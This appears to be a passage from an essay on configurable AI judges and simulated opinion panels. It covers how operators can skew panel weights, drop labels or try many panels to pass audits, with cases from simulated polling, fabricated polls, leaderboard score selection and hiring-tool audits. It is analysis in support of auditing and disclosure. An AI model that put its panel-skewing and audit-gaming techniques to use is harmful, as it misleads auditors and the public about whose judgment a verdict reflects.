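Limiting what a judge may approve does not stop its operator from misdescribing whose approval it predicts. A company could test harmless answers on a panel drawn mostly from one group and then announce that "people" liked them. There is no documented case of a company doing this with a configurable judge. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polling. In 2026, a news outlet reported simulated people's answers as real people's, and two supposed pollsters invented their results.

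### From 48 percent to 68

An invented example separates the misuse into four steps. Suppose that 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B approve of a policy, and that A makes up 20 percent of the public. True approval is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 percent, just short of a majority. An operator who wants a better figure can do the following:

1. Choose the groups. Leaving B out altogether would give 80 percent, but a critic would soon ask where B was, so the panel includes both.
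2. Set the weights. With 70 percent of the weight on A, approval is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 percent.
3. Reduce the spread of views to one figure. The operator publishes the 68 percent without the group results, which would have revealed that most of B disapproves.
4. Drop the label, so that "68 percent of a panel weighted 70 percent to group A" becomes "68 percent of people".

Both group estimates are correct, so checking them against the views of real members of A and B would not reveal the error. The error comes entirely from the weights and equals the excess weight on A multiplied by the gap between the groups, or (0.7 − 0.2) × (80 − 40) = 20 points. With more than two groups, the error is at most the share of weight placed on the wrong groups multiplied by the gap between the most and least approving groups. Skewing a panel can therefore shift the result most when the groups disagree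 most, which is also when a claim of general agreement is most misleading.

The skew can be slight. Approval reaches 50 percent when A has 25 percent of the weight, so moving six points from B to A turns a minority into a majority. An operator could defend a shift that small as a correction for an outdated census or as extra representation for a small group.

The first three steps are often legitimate. A school might reasonably give parents most of the weight in a panel about homework. The moderators who composed juries for Gordon and colleagues gave non-White jurors extra seats, which would have misled people only if the moderators had described the verdicts as the average user's. A judge that must either keep or remove a comment has to turn many views into one verdict.

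The third step, though, loses more information with a judge than with a poll. Suppose a panel rates 1,000 chatbot answers and 55 percent of it, by weight, favours each one. Under a majority rule all 1,000 pass, and the company can report that its panel approved 100 percent of the answers, although 45 percent of the panel disliked each one. A language model may also have narrowed the spread of opinion before the operator does anything with it, since Smith found that synthetic samples make some answers look nearly universal.

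### The majority that trusted its doctors

The best-documented case of a lost label involves a simulated poll. On March 19, 2026, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with a philanthropist about maternal health, cited new findings that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Aaru, a start-up that sells simulated populations, had produced the findings for Heartland Forward, a non-profit policy group in Arkansas. As Weatherby and Recht point out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, the story didn't originally say that these people were simulated. Axios later inserted "an AI simulation research firm" after Aaru's name and added an editor's note about the change, but the sentence still refers to "a majority of people".

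Heartland Forward disclosed that its poll was simulated, but readers could easily miss this. Its press release (2026) described "new national research" and a "rare and powerful national consensus", and mentioned only near the end that Aaru had used a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". A hurried reader could easily think that adults had answered questions. The summary of results, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), explains more clearly that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals using real demographic and behavioural data, but this explanation also comes at the end.

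The reasons for caution disappeared along with the label. The majorities were 52.6 percent for physicians and 52.1 percent for nurses. The simulation of 16 survey questions by Morris and colleagues had an average national error of 6.6 points, and an error of that size could have produced both majorities. Axios also changed the wording, from physicians and nurses as trusted messengers in the summary to people's trust in "their own" doctors.

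The missing label is a bigger problem for other claims in the release than for the one Axios picked up. Heartland Forward wrote that nearly 60 percent of Americans "report" direct or secondhand experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth. But the respondents were simulated, so the figure is a model's estimate of how common such experiences are, worded as if people had reported them. Heartland Forward also said that support for reform holds across political lines, although party isn't among the traits listed in the release as defining the study's fifteen segments.

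None of this is evidence that anyone skewed the panel. Aaru oversampled nine Southern states with high maternal mortality, but pollsters often oversample a group they want to study closely, and this doesn't distort the national figures if they weight the group back down. Neither document gives the weights, so outsiders can't check whether Aaru did that. But the weights probably didn't create the majority. According to the summary, majorities trusted physicians and nurses in every audience, and if every group is above 50 percent, any weighted average of them is too. If the figure was wrong, the error was more likely in the group estimates.

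The case shows how a label can disappear without anyone intending to deceive. Aaru's simulated respondents became "Americans" in its client's release and "people" in a news story. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) reported another figure from the same study, that 88 percent of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, and attributed it to the non-profit. A judge's verdict could lose its label in the same way when it passes from an evaluation team to a marketing department to a journalist, but that is an inference from a poll about health policy.

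Aaru's *How a simulation works* shows what the first two steps look like in a commercial tool. The customer describes each audience in ordinary language and sets the number of simulated people in it. The demonstration uses a fictional grocer and three audiences of 10,000 each. If the grocer pooled them, each would count for a third of the total, whatever its share of real shoppers. One audience is defined as people who readily try unfamiliar store-brand products, and its members are asked what would make them try the grocer's store brand. A high figure for that group would partly reflect how it was defined. The figure would be badly misleading as a claim about "shoppers", but it does no harm while it stays attached to its audience, and Aaru does return results by audience.

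Aaru also acknowledges on that page that its model is still limited by bias and gaps in coverage. Heartland Forward's summary describes Aaru much less carefully, presenting the approach as "not subject to a range of factors like bias".

Some polling organisations have responded by keeping simulations out of their figures. Gallup won't use simulated responses in its published population estimates. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) sets out a stricter policy for its polling averages, which excludes even polls that mix real and simulated respondents. One reason it gives is that simulations sometimes draw on earlier polls. If polls also include simulations, each will increasingly repeat the other, and the results may no longer reflect what the public thinks. The same could happen to AI judges trained on other judges' labels.

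### Polls with nobody in them

Aaru's findings came from a simulation, which someone can test against real answers to find out how wrong it is. Weatherby and Recht call the findings "made up", which blurs the difference between them and the numbers that two other organisations invented in 2026.

In August, a previously unknown organisation called Median Strategies published at least three fake election polls. One showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, leading her challenger by about 12 points, and Bass cited it as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. Another gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Her opponent won by half a point, according to *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026). Median then admitted that it had fabricated the results and called them a "social experiment". The American Association for Public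 Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) condemned the polls and emphasised that nobody had answered any questions.

Bass's campaign, which had a reason to like the result, spread the Los Angeles poll, as did the California Post. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne had a reason to doubt it, since they had to decide whether to put Median's polls in their databases. They noticed that basic information was missing, asked for it, got no reply and left the polls out, according to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026). Mary Radcliffe, who leads research at FiftyPlusOne, conceded that Median might have passed the check if it had invented plausible answers to her questions.

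Two months later another group did just that. Wedgewood Polls gave FiftyPlusOne two names and a methodology statement. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*). Aggregators including the New York Times listed more than a dozen of Wedgewood's polls. RealClearPolitics did not, because the firm had no track record, no staff directory and a website that looked like a placeholder.

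*Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) describes how FiftyPlusOne uncovered fraud by the pollster Wedgewood. FiftyPlusOne became suspicious of a Mississippi poll and obtained the raw data, which matched the state's population surprisingly well for an online sample without quotas. It then paid $900 to put the same questionnaire to people from the survey provider Wedgewood claimed to have used. In the real sample, 48 percent of respondents were White, compared with 67 percent in Wedgewood's. The ID numbers in Wedgewood's file had the wrong format, and the numbers that should have followed the order of completion were unrelated to it. Wedgewood confessed when FiftyPlusOne asked for comment. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), which describes a project monitoring seven AI and search platforms, reports that Wedgewood's invented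 results had by then appeared in AI systems' answers about 15 midterm races.

Neither group used a retuned judge, so these cases aren't evidence of how often people skew panels. They suggest that people would do little to challenge an unlabelled figure they like, and that even careful checkers can fail when they rely on the source's own answers.

FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood because real fieldwork is messy and leaves traces, such as lopsided samples and odd ID numbers. A simulated panel would be harder to check this way, because it leaves no such traces and its neat demographics wouldn't be suspicious. It would be easier to check by rerunning it, which nobody can do exactly with a human poll. An outsider could do this at little cost, but only with the same model, instructions and weights.

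### Which public?

Unlike Wedgewood, the operator of a configurable judge may not have to lie, because "the public" has several defensible meanings. In the invented example, suppose that group A makes up 20 percent of adults, 27 percent of registered voters and 33 percent of the people who use a company's product. Approval is then 48 percent among adults, 50.8 percent among voters and 53.2 percent among users. All three figures are correct, so a company that calculates them all and publishes the last as "public support" is dishonest only in how it labels the figure.

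Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured how much a similar choice matters in practice. They studied a million synthetic Korean profiles that Nvidia, the chipmaker, released in April 2026 for simulating people in Korea. They sorted the profiles into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared each cell's share with official statistics. Their measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

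distance = ½ Σ |q_c − p_c|

Here q_c is the share of profiles in cell c and p_c is the official share. The distance is also the largest gap between the two sources in the share of any subgroup made up of these cells. In the earlier example, it is the share of the weight on the wrong groups, which was 50 percentage points for the panel that reported 68 percent.

The profiles never changed, but the distance depended heavily on which official statistic Song and Hong compared them with.

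| Official statistic | Distance from the profiles |
|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 1.81 points |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.75 points |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 1.42 points |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56 points |
| 2025 census, Korean nationals only | 1.39 points |

Part of the variation comes from the population getting older. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2 percent of the profiles, the same as their share of registered residents in January 2025. By April 2026, their share of residents had risen to 16.3 percent. Someone who compared the profiles only with the later figure might conclude that they were made with too few old people, when the main problem is that they are out of date. Nvidia's documentation lists the national statistics service among its sources but doesn't identify the tables, dates or definition of the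 population used, so a customer can't tell which population the profiles were meant to match.

Even the largest of these distances is no greater than the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people, and reweighting the 204 cells reduces it to zero. Picking a favourable reference could move a result from 49 to 51 percent, but not from 48 to 68. The study's practical warning is about claims of representativeness. A vendor could truthfully advertise a gap of 0.56 points and a critic could truthfully reply that it is 1.81, so readers need to know the population and date used to interpret either figure.

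A close demographic match also leaves a lot unchecked. Song and Hong compared the demographics of the data, not how the simulated people would answer, and they cite an earlier audit in which other combinations of traits in the same profiles matched poorly. A match on sex, age and province also cannot show that every group is included. The 2024 census counted 1.9 million foreign residents among Korea's 44.6 million people aged 19 and over, and a panel could match that whole population exactly on all three traits without including any foreign residents.

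### Blaming the panel

An operator can also misrepresent who made a decision. Gordon and colleagues warn that jury learning could help a platform avoid taking a position on broad policy questions and escape blame for its moderation decisions. They call this risk "abdication of responsibility" and say it arises because their design does not specify who uses the tool or what overarching policy governs its use.

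Suppose a platform's most popular broadcaster posts insults about immigrants. Removing the posts would anger a large audience, and openly defending them would anger advertisers. The platform therefore builds a panel mostly from people like the broadcaster's followers. The panel rates the posts 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 4, below the removal threshold of 1, so they stay up. The platform then announces that a "community jury" found them acceptable. But the platform chose the jurors and the threshold that produced this result, and it chose to treat the result as binding.

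An accurate label doesn't fully prevent this. The platform could publish every weight and still insist that the decision was the jury's. Readers would know whose views the panel predicted, but might direct their complaints at the jury instead of the platform.

The word "jury" helps the platform because real juries have earned some respect. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which juries of platform members made contested decisions seem more legitimate. Those members could argue with each other, refuse to take part or complain in public if the platform misreported their verdict. Simulated jurors can't do any of this, and the real people they are supposed to represent may never learn that the panel exists, yet may still be blamed for its decisions. If a platform removes a cartoon and attributes the decision to a panel of "Muslim users", angry readers could turn on Muslims, who had no say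 in it. Persona prompting represents some groups so poorly that most Muslims might even have wanted the cartoon left up.

Delegating a decision isn't always an evasion, since a platform gives up some control if it fixes a panel's composition before seeing any verdicts and then follows even the verdicts it dislikes. The broadcaster's platform kept full control, because it could have chosen another panel if the first had returned 1.2.

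### What ordinary labels already hide

Ordinary classifiers and benchmarks already present one group's preferences as general agreement. The group is whoever signs up to label data, and each person's influence depends on how many items they complete. A majority vote then reduces the ratings to one label, so a comment appears in the finished dataset as "toxic" with no record of who found it toxic. Gordon and colleagues give the example of an activist who wonders whether an AI removed her posts because the people who labelled its training data had different politics from hers, and who currently has no way to find out.

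Such labels are in one respect more misleading than a skewed panel, because "toxic" looks like a property of the comment. Readers who see "68 percent of people approve" can tell that it is a claim about opinion and ask which people. Gordon and colleagues argue that choosing the people explicitly is often better than taking whatever views a large and somewhat random dataset contains and correcting the results afterwards. If the platform published its panel and the group estimates, the activist could see whose ratings had led to the removal and argue that the panel should have been different.

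However, an accidental mix is safer than a configurable one in that nobody picked it to get a particular answer. It also stays the same from one verdict to the next, and a fixed panel, even a skewed one, sometimes produces results its operator doesn't want. To continue the invented example, suppose the company also wants to show support for a second policy, which 30 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B approve.

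| Panel | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| A at its true share, 20% | 48% | 54% |
| A at 70% | 68% | 39% |
| A at 70% for the first policy and 20% for the second | 68% | 54% |

The panel that gives the first policy a majority leaves the second without one, so a company that had to use the same panel for every announcement couldn't report majority support for both. If it can retune its AI judge for each announcement, it can report both majorities. It can also look at the results before deciding which panel to mention, which it could hardly afford if every attempt meant hiring new raters.

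A configurable judge therefore improves on majority labels when the operator commits to a panel in advance and keeps a description of that panel attached to the verdict. If the operator publishes only the verdict, the activist knows no more than before about whose views counted. She also has a new reason for suspicion, because the platform may have tried several panels and kept the one that wanted her posts removed.

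## Passing an audit by choosing whose standards count

Unlike a platform that tries several panels until one wants a post removed, a company under audit has to satisfy somebody other than itself. It usually does this by reaching a pass mark, and the result may decide whether it can sell its product. If the audit uses a configurable judge and the company chooses the panel, the company can often determine the result too.

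None of the studies below documents a company passing an audit by choosing whose standards count. They measure how much results change when people choose different settings for simulated respondents or AI labellers, describe how AI companies chose which leaderboard scores to publish, and examine other ways to mislead a fairness audit.

### Any score between the lowest and the highest

Suppose an audit tests whether a chatbot's answers are respectful. On a scale from 0 to 1, group A rates them 0.80 on average, group B 0.55 and group C 0.30. The groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the chatbot's users, and the pass mark is 0.70.

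| Weights for A, B and C | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (real shares) | 0.400 + 0.165 + 0.060 = 0.625 | Fail |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.560 + 0.165 + 0 = 0.725 | Pass |
| 65%, 30%, 5% | 0.520 + 0.165 + 0.015 = 0.700 | Pass |

A critic would probably notice that the second panel leaves out the group that likes the chatbot least. The third panel includes everyone, and the chatbot still passes.

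A panel score is a weighted average of the group estimates, so it can't be lower than the lowest estimate or higher than the highest. An auditee who sets the weights can reach any score in between. If the highest group gets a share t of the weight and the lowest gets the rest, the score is

lowest + t × (highest − lowest)

which rises smoothly from one end of the range to the other as t goes from 0 to 1. In the example, t = 0.8 gives 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.70. No panel could bring this chatbot up to 0.85.

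Dividing people into finer groups usually widens the range of possible scores, because a group's average lies between the averages of its parts. Suppose that half of group A gives the chatbot 0.90 and the other half 0.70, while half of group B gives it 0.75 and the other half 0.35. The auditee could fill A's and B's places on the panel with only the more approving halves. The score would then be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.735, a pass. The panel would still match the real shares of A, B and C exactly, so an auditor who compared those shares with the user statistics would find nothing wrong.

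The audited company might also have a respectable reason for its choice of panel. For example, it might give group C little weight because that group rarely uses the chatbot. But group C may rarely use the chatbot because it finds the answers disrespectful, in which case weighting by use would hide the problem the audit was supposed to find.

### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

An auditee doesn't have to find a favourable panel by trial and error. The jury-learning program's search for the smallest change that reverses a verdict would find one, which Gordon and colleagues call a *counterfactual jury*. If p_k is the number of seats that group k has now and p*_k is its number in the new jury, the program minimises

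Σ (p_k − p*_k)²

while keeping the total at twelve seats and requiring the new average to fall on the other side of the threshold.

With twelve seats, the closest match to the real shares in the example is six for A, four for B and two for C, which scores 0.633. Nine of the 91 ways to divide twelve seats among three groups pass. The search would return eight, four and none, which scores 0.717. This moves two seats from C to A, so the squared changes sum to 2² + 2² = 8. A jury of nine, two and one also scores 0.717, but its squared changes sum to 14. An auditee who cared about appearances would probably prefer the second jury despite the larger change, because C keeps a seat.

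An auditor can run the same search to find out how fragile a pass is. With continuous weights, the smallest share of weight that has to move is

(score − pass mark) / (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

as long as the highest group has that much weight to give up. For the panel of 70, 30 and 0 percent, this is (0.725 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 5 percent. The auditor could therefore report that, with group B at its real share of 30 percent, the chatbot passes only if group C gets no more than 5 percent of the weight, although C makes up 20 percent of users. This tells a reader much more than a score of 0.725 does.

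A fragile pass is not proof of gaming, since an honestly chosen panel can also score just above the pass mark. A heavily skewed panel can also give a less fragile pass than a slightly skewed one. If the auditee gave group A all the weight, the score would be 0.80, and 20 percent of the weight could move to C before the chatbot failed. An auditor should therefore start the search from the groups' real shares and measure how far the auditee had to move from them to get a pass. The smallest such move here is 15 percent of the weight.

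Both uses of the search depend on accurate group estimates. If the judge misrepresents group C, the auditor's report of what excluding C concealed will also be wrong.

### Twenty tries

An auditee can also pass by luck, without skewing the weights at all. Two simulated panels with the same target distribution can return different scores because they use different models, personas or wording. Suppose each panel has a 5 percent chance of passing a system that ought to fail. If an auditee tries 20 independent panels, the chance that at least one passes is

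1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. It is 23 percent with five panels and 90 percent with 45. An auditee can run 20 simulated panels in an afternoon and report one.

The calculation assumes that the panels' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they all use the same language model. If every panel made the same error, 20 tries would be no better than one. An auditee's gain in practice depends on how much the results vary between reasonable settings, which two studies have measured in related contexts.

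In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 real people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. One asked whether people generally get what they deserve, and the other about gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways by varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information in the prompt, and the number of questions per prompt.

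Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. Among the simulated people, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none. One version of GPT-3.5 came close to the human result, with 0.24, but when Cummins raised only its temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) from 1 to 1.5, the correlation fell to −0.18.

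The simulations look worse than they were because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But a researcher who simulates 85 people can get 252 results and choose among them, whereas recruiting 85 people gives only one.

The second study repeated part of a widely cited 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, using 500 respondents to a 2016 American election survey. Models predicted each respondent's answer to one question from their other answers. Cummins then compared the pattern of relationships among eleven items in the real and simulated data. Of 66 configurations, 53 produced enough usable answers for the full comparison, and their correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the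 original paper. A vendor quoting the highest figure and a critic quoting the lowest could both defend the settings used.

An auditor can't solve this by requiring everyone to use the best settings, because the best settings differ from task to task. When Cummins estimated the correlation in the first study, settings similar to those that did best in the second did worse than most. Even a configuration shown to match human data may not match data from other people. In one check, Cummins picked the settings that best matched half of the 85 people, which gave a correlation of 0.169 where the real one was 0.165. On the other half, the same settings gave −0.02 where the real correlation was 0.357. The same check worked much better with the 500 survey respondents, probably because there were more of them.

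Cummins measured accuracy, and nobody in either study had to pass anything. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an auditee's situation because it looked at statistical significance, which, like an audit's pass mark, is a threshold people want to cross. The study used 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts for each task. The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

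For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3 percent. A researcher using only the seven best models could still have produced a false difference for 69.7 percent of hypotheses and hidden a real one for 68.1 percent. Baumann and colleagues warn that readers could hardly tell such a result from an honest one, because each model and prompt is a reasonable choice.

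The 64 percent calculation assumes a 5 percent chance of a false pass per panel, but each of the seven best models found a false difference about 27 percent of the time. If errors had been independent across the 35 combinations of these models with five prompts, at least one combination would have found a false difference for practically every hypothesis. This happened for only 69.7 percent of hypotheses, so the combinations evidently tended to go wrong on the same ones. If each panel did have a 5 percent chance of a false pass, an auditee who tried 20 similar panels would therefore gain less than the calculation implies, but a simulated panel's chance may be much higher than 5 percent.

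The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer labelling mistakes. But Cummins found no sign that newer models simulated people better than older ones. Baumann and colleagues also made the labelling easier by removing texts on which human annotators disagreed. AI judges often score such contested items, so an auditee might have more room to influence the result than the labelling results suggest.

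Fixing the groups and their weights would not remove all of this freedom, because someone still has to choose the model and decide what it sees. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without seeing other responses to the question. Seeing the other responses raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. Guerra and colleagues add that evaluators rarely report such settings. An auditee could therefore influence the ratings by changing what the judge reads, without altering the panel.

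### Choosing which score to publish

Some AI companies have already chosen which scores to publish on a prominent leaderboard, although they varied the model being judged instead of the panel judging it. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that low-rank reward models also use. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

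To find out how much luck could affect a rating, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's organisers. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had an error range of about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap, but a company that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from such a gap every time.

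If the error ranges are 95 percent intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good models would be expected to score roughly 20 points above its true level. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one also finds a model that voters prefer, which is a legitimate reason for testing. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much the company gained. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

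The companies on Chatbot Arena couldn't choose who voted, but an auditee with a configurable judge could vary both the system and the panel. If it tested 27 versions on 20 panels, it would have 540 scores to choose from.

Companies can also train a model to please a known set of raters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from none to 70 percent, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks. Fixing an audit's panel in advance would stop an auditee from choosing a more favorable one, but would also give it time to train its system for that panel.

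### Lessons from fairness audits

Companies could mislead auditors long before configurable judges existed. One way is fairwashing, which means presenting an unfair system as fair by explaining its decisions with a fairer set of rules. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the idea and LaundryML, an algorithm that generates many simple lists of rules imitating a system's decisions and looks for one that matches them closely and appears fair. A bank could use such a list to justify refusing a loan, even if its system had relied on something else.

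Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that these explanations can also rationalise decisions they were not built to explain, and can transfer from one system to another. They concluded that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

Choosing a panel resembles fairwashing in that someone generates many defensible candidates and keeps the most flattering one. It is harder to expose in one respect, because the results may reflect the panel members' views perfectly. An investigator with full access to the system could show that a fairwashed explanation misdescribes it, but to challenge a chosen panel, the investigator would have to argue that other people's views should have counted.

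A company that passes an audit honestly could still replace its system afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proved that checking more cases reduces the room for this kind of manipulation but does not eliminate it on any limited budget. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that the platform only has to appear fair, because the pressure on it comes from outside. The paper describes audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem.

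New York City's hiring law is the nearest real example of loose rules about an audit's population. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. The audit reports the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, along with each group's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

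These audits measure what happened to a population of job applicants, not what the applicants think of the tool. Even so, whoever chooses the applicants influences the ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the city's rules call for historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers' use.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
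|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 120 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Both combined | 170 of 400 | 150 of 400 | 0.88 |

The first employer has a ratio well below 0.8, but the combined data would put it comfortably above.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits conducted under the law and built software to automate them. They say lawmakers elsewhere should address challenges including data requirements, demographic inclusiveness and data reliability.

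*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) collected 116 of these audits and found similar weaknesses. Audits combined data opaquely, used test data in problematic ways and lacked demographic information about some applicants. Many tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 standard could have fallen below it, depending on which groups those applicants belonged to. Excluding people whose group is unknown has the same effect on the calculation as giving them no weight.

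Gerchick and colleagues also mention "discrimination-hacking", a term from earlier research for selecting data or models with more desirable results to give a misleading picture of bias. They raise it as a concern about such audits and don't accuse any employer of it. Employers can avoid a bad result more simply by deciding that the law doesn't cover their tool, which they have wide latitude to do. The researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies, but because of that latitude, the missing audits don't prove that anyone broke the law.

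### Whose idea of neutral?

Tests of political neutrality are especially exposed to this problem because people with different politics disagree about what neutral means. These tests also matter commercially in the United States, where federal agencies may buy language models only under contracts that require neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget set the rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum implementing an executive order by President Trump. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the rules in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

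It sets two principles. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

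The neutrality principle therefore depends partly on the developer's intent, which no panel can measure. A model that seems biased to most of the public could arguably comply if its developer didn't intend the bias. A model with a deliberate slant would violate the principle even if most people liked the slant.

Agencies must ask every vendor for general documents, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a test, but it doesn't prescribe a test, a pass mark or a population whose judgment counts. A vendor that had run several tests could be tempted to submit the most flattering one, and the memorandum doesn't explicitly require the vendor to list the others.

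Reasonable standards can lead to different results. Suppose a vendor is choosing between two styles of answering political questions. Style X seems neutral to 80 percent of Democrats, 60 percent of independents and 40 percent of Republicans. Style Y seems neutral to 60, 58 and 60 percent of those groups, respectively. These figures and the shares in the table are invented.

| Standard | Style X | Style Y | Better style |
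|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the public (30% Democrats, 40% independents, 30% Republicans) | 60.0% | 59.2% | X |
| Average of customers (50%, 30%, 20%) | 66.0% | 59.4% | X |
| Average of customers (20%, 30%, 50%) | 54.0% | 59.4% | Y |
| Gap between the two parties | 40 points | 0 points | Y |

A vendor that preferred style X could report that its answers seem neutral to more of the public, and a critic could reply, just as accurately, that most Republicans don't find them neutral.

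Audits that use paired prompts also depend on whose standards count. A tester might, for example, ask a model to argue for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and check whether it makes equal effort. Somebody has to choose the pairs, and a judge has to decide whether two different arguments are equally good. Supporters and opponents of gun control may well disagree about that, so the result can depend on the judge's target population.

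Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth. If a tester asked for evidence that vaccines cause autism and then for evidence that they don't, a model that made both cases equally convincing would do well on symmetry and badly on truth-seeking. The tester therefore has to decide which political questions have a factual answer, and people disagree about that along political lines too.

The federal rules give users a direct say. Agencies must let their staff report outputs that violate the principles, and vendors must provide a way for users to send feedback. The people who complain are unlikely to be typical of the staff, let alone of the public, and an organised group could send many complaints about answers that most users consider fair. A vendor that retrained its model to reduce complaints would adopt the complainers' idea of neutrality, possibly without knowing who they were.

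The government could instead prescribe a single test and panel for every vendor. This would prevent vendors from choosing a favourable standard, but officials, who have political interests, would then decide whose idea of neutrality counts.

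## Disclosing the target distribution

Other people can object to a vendor's or government's choice of panel only if they know what it was. The most direct safeguard is to require operators to publish the target distribution with the verdicts. Nobody has tested this on a configurable judge, so any prediction of its effects has to rely on how the misuses work and on disclosure rules in other fields.

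### What the operator would publish

The groups and their weights are the core of a disclosure, but they aren't enough. "40 percent women" doesn't tell a reader whether the judge learned from thousands of women's ratings or from an instruction to answer as a woman would. The operator should also publish:

- who chose the groups and weights, and why
- where the human labels came from, and how many each group supplied
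- how far the judge's estimates were from real ratings, for each group
- how the operator combined the groups' views, including any threshold
- the result for each group separately
- every other panel the operator tried, with its result

A hypothetical video game forum might fill this in as follows for a judge that rates comments from 0 to 4 and removes the toxic ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
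| Target population | Adults who posted in the past year (leaves out under-18s, who supplied no labels) |
| How the forum assigned people to groups | Users' own answers to a question about gender |
| Who chose the weights | The forum's safety team, after consulting 12 players |
| Reason | Women and non-binary players report most of the abuse |
| Source of labels | Forum users, paid to rate 20 comments each |
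| Combination | Weighted average of the group estimates; a comment comes down at 1 or more |
| Result | Removes 5.1% of test comments |
| Other panels tried | Users' real shares (removes 3.9%); equal thirds (removes 6.0%) |

| Group | Share of users | Weight | Raters | Labels | Typical error | Test comments it alone would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 40% | 240 | 4,800 | 0.15 | 7% |
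| Men | 75% | 50% | 600 | 12,000 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Non-binary | 5% | 10% | 18 | 360 | 0.45 | 9% |

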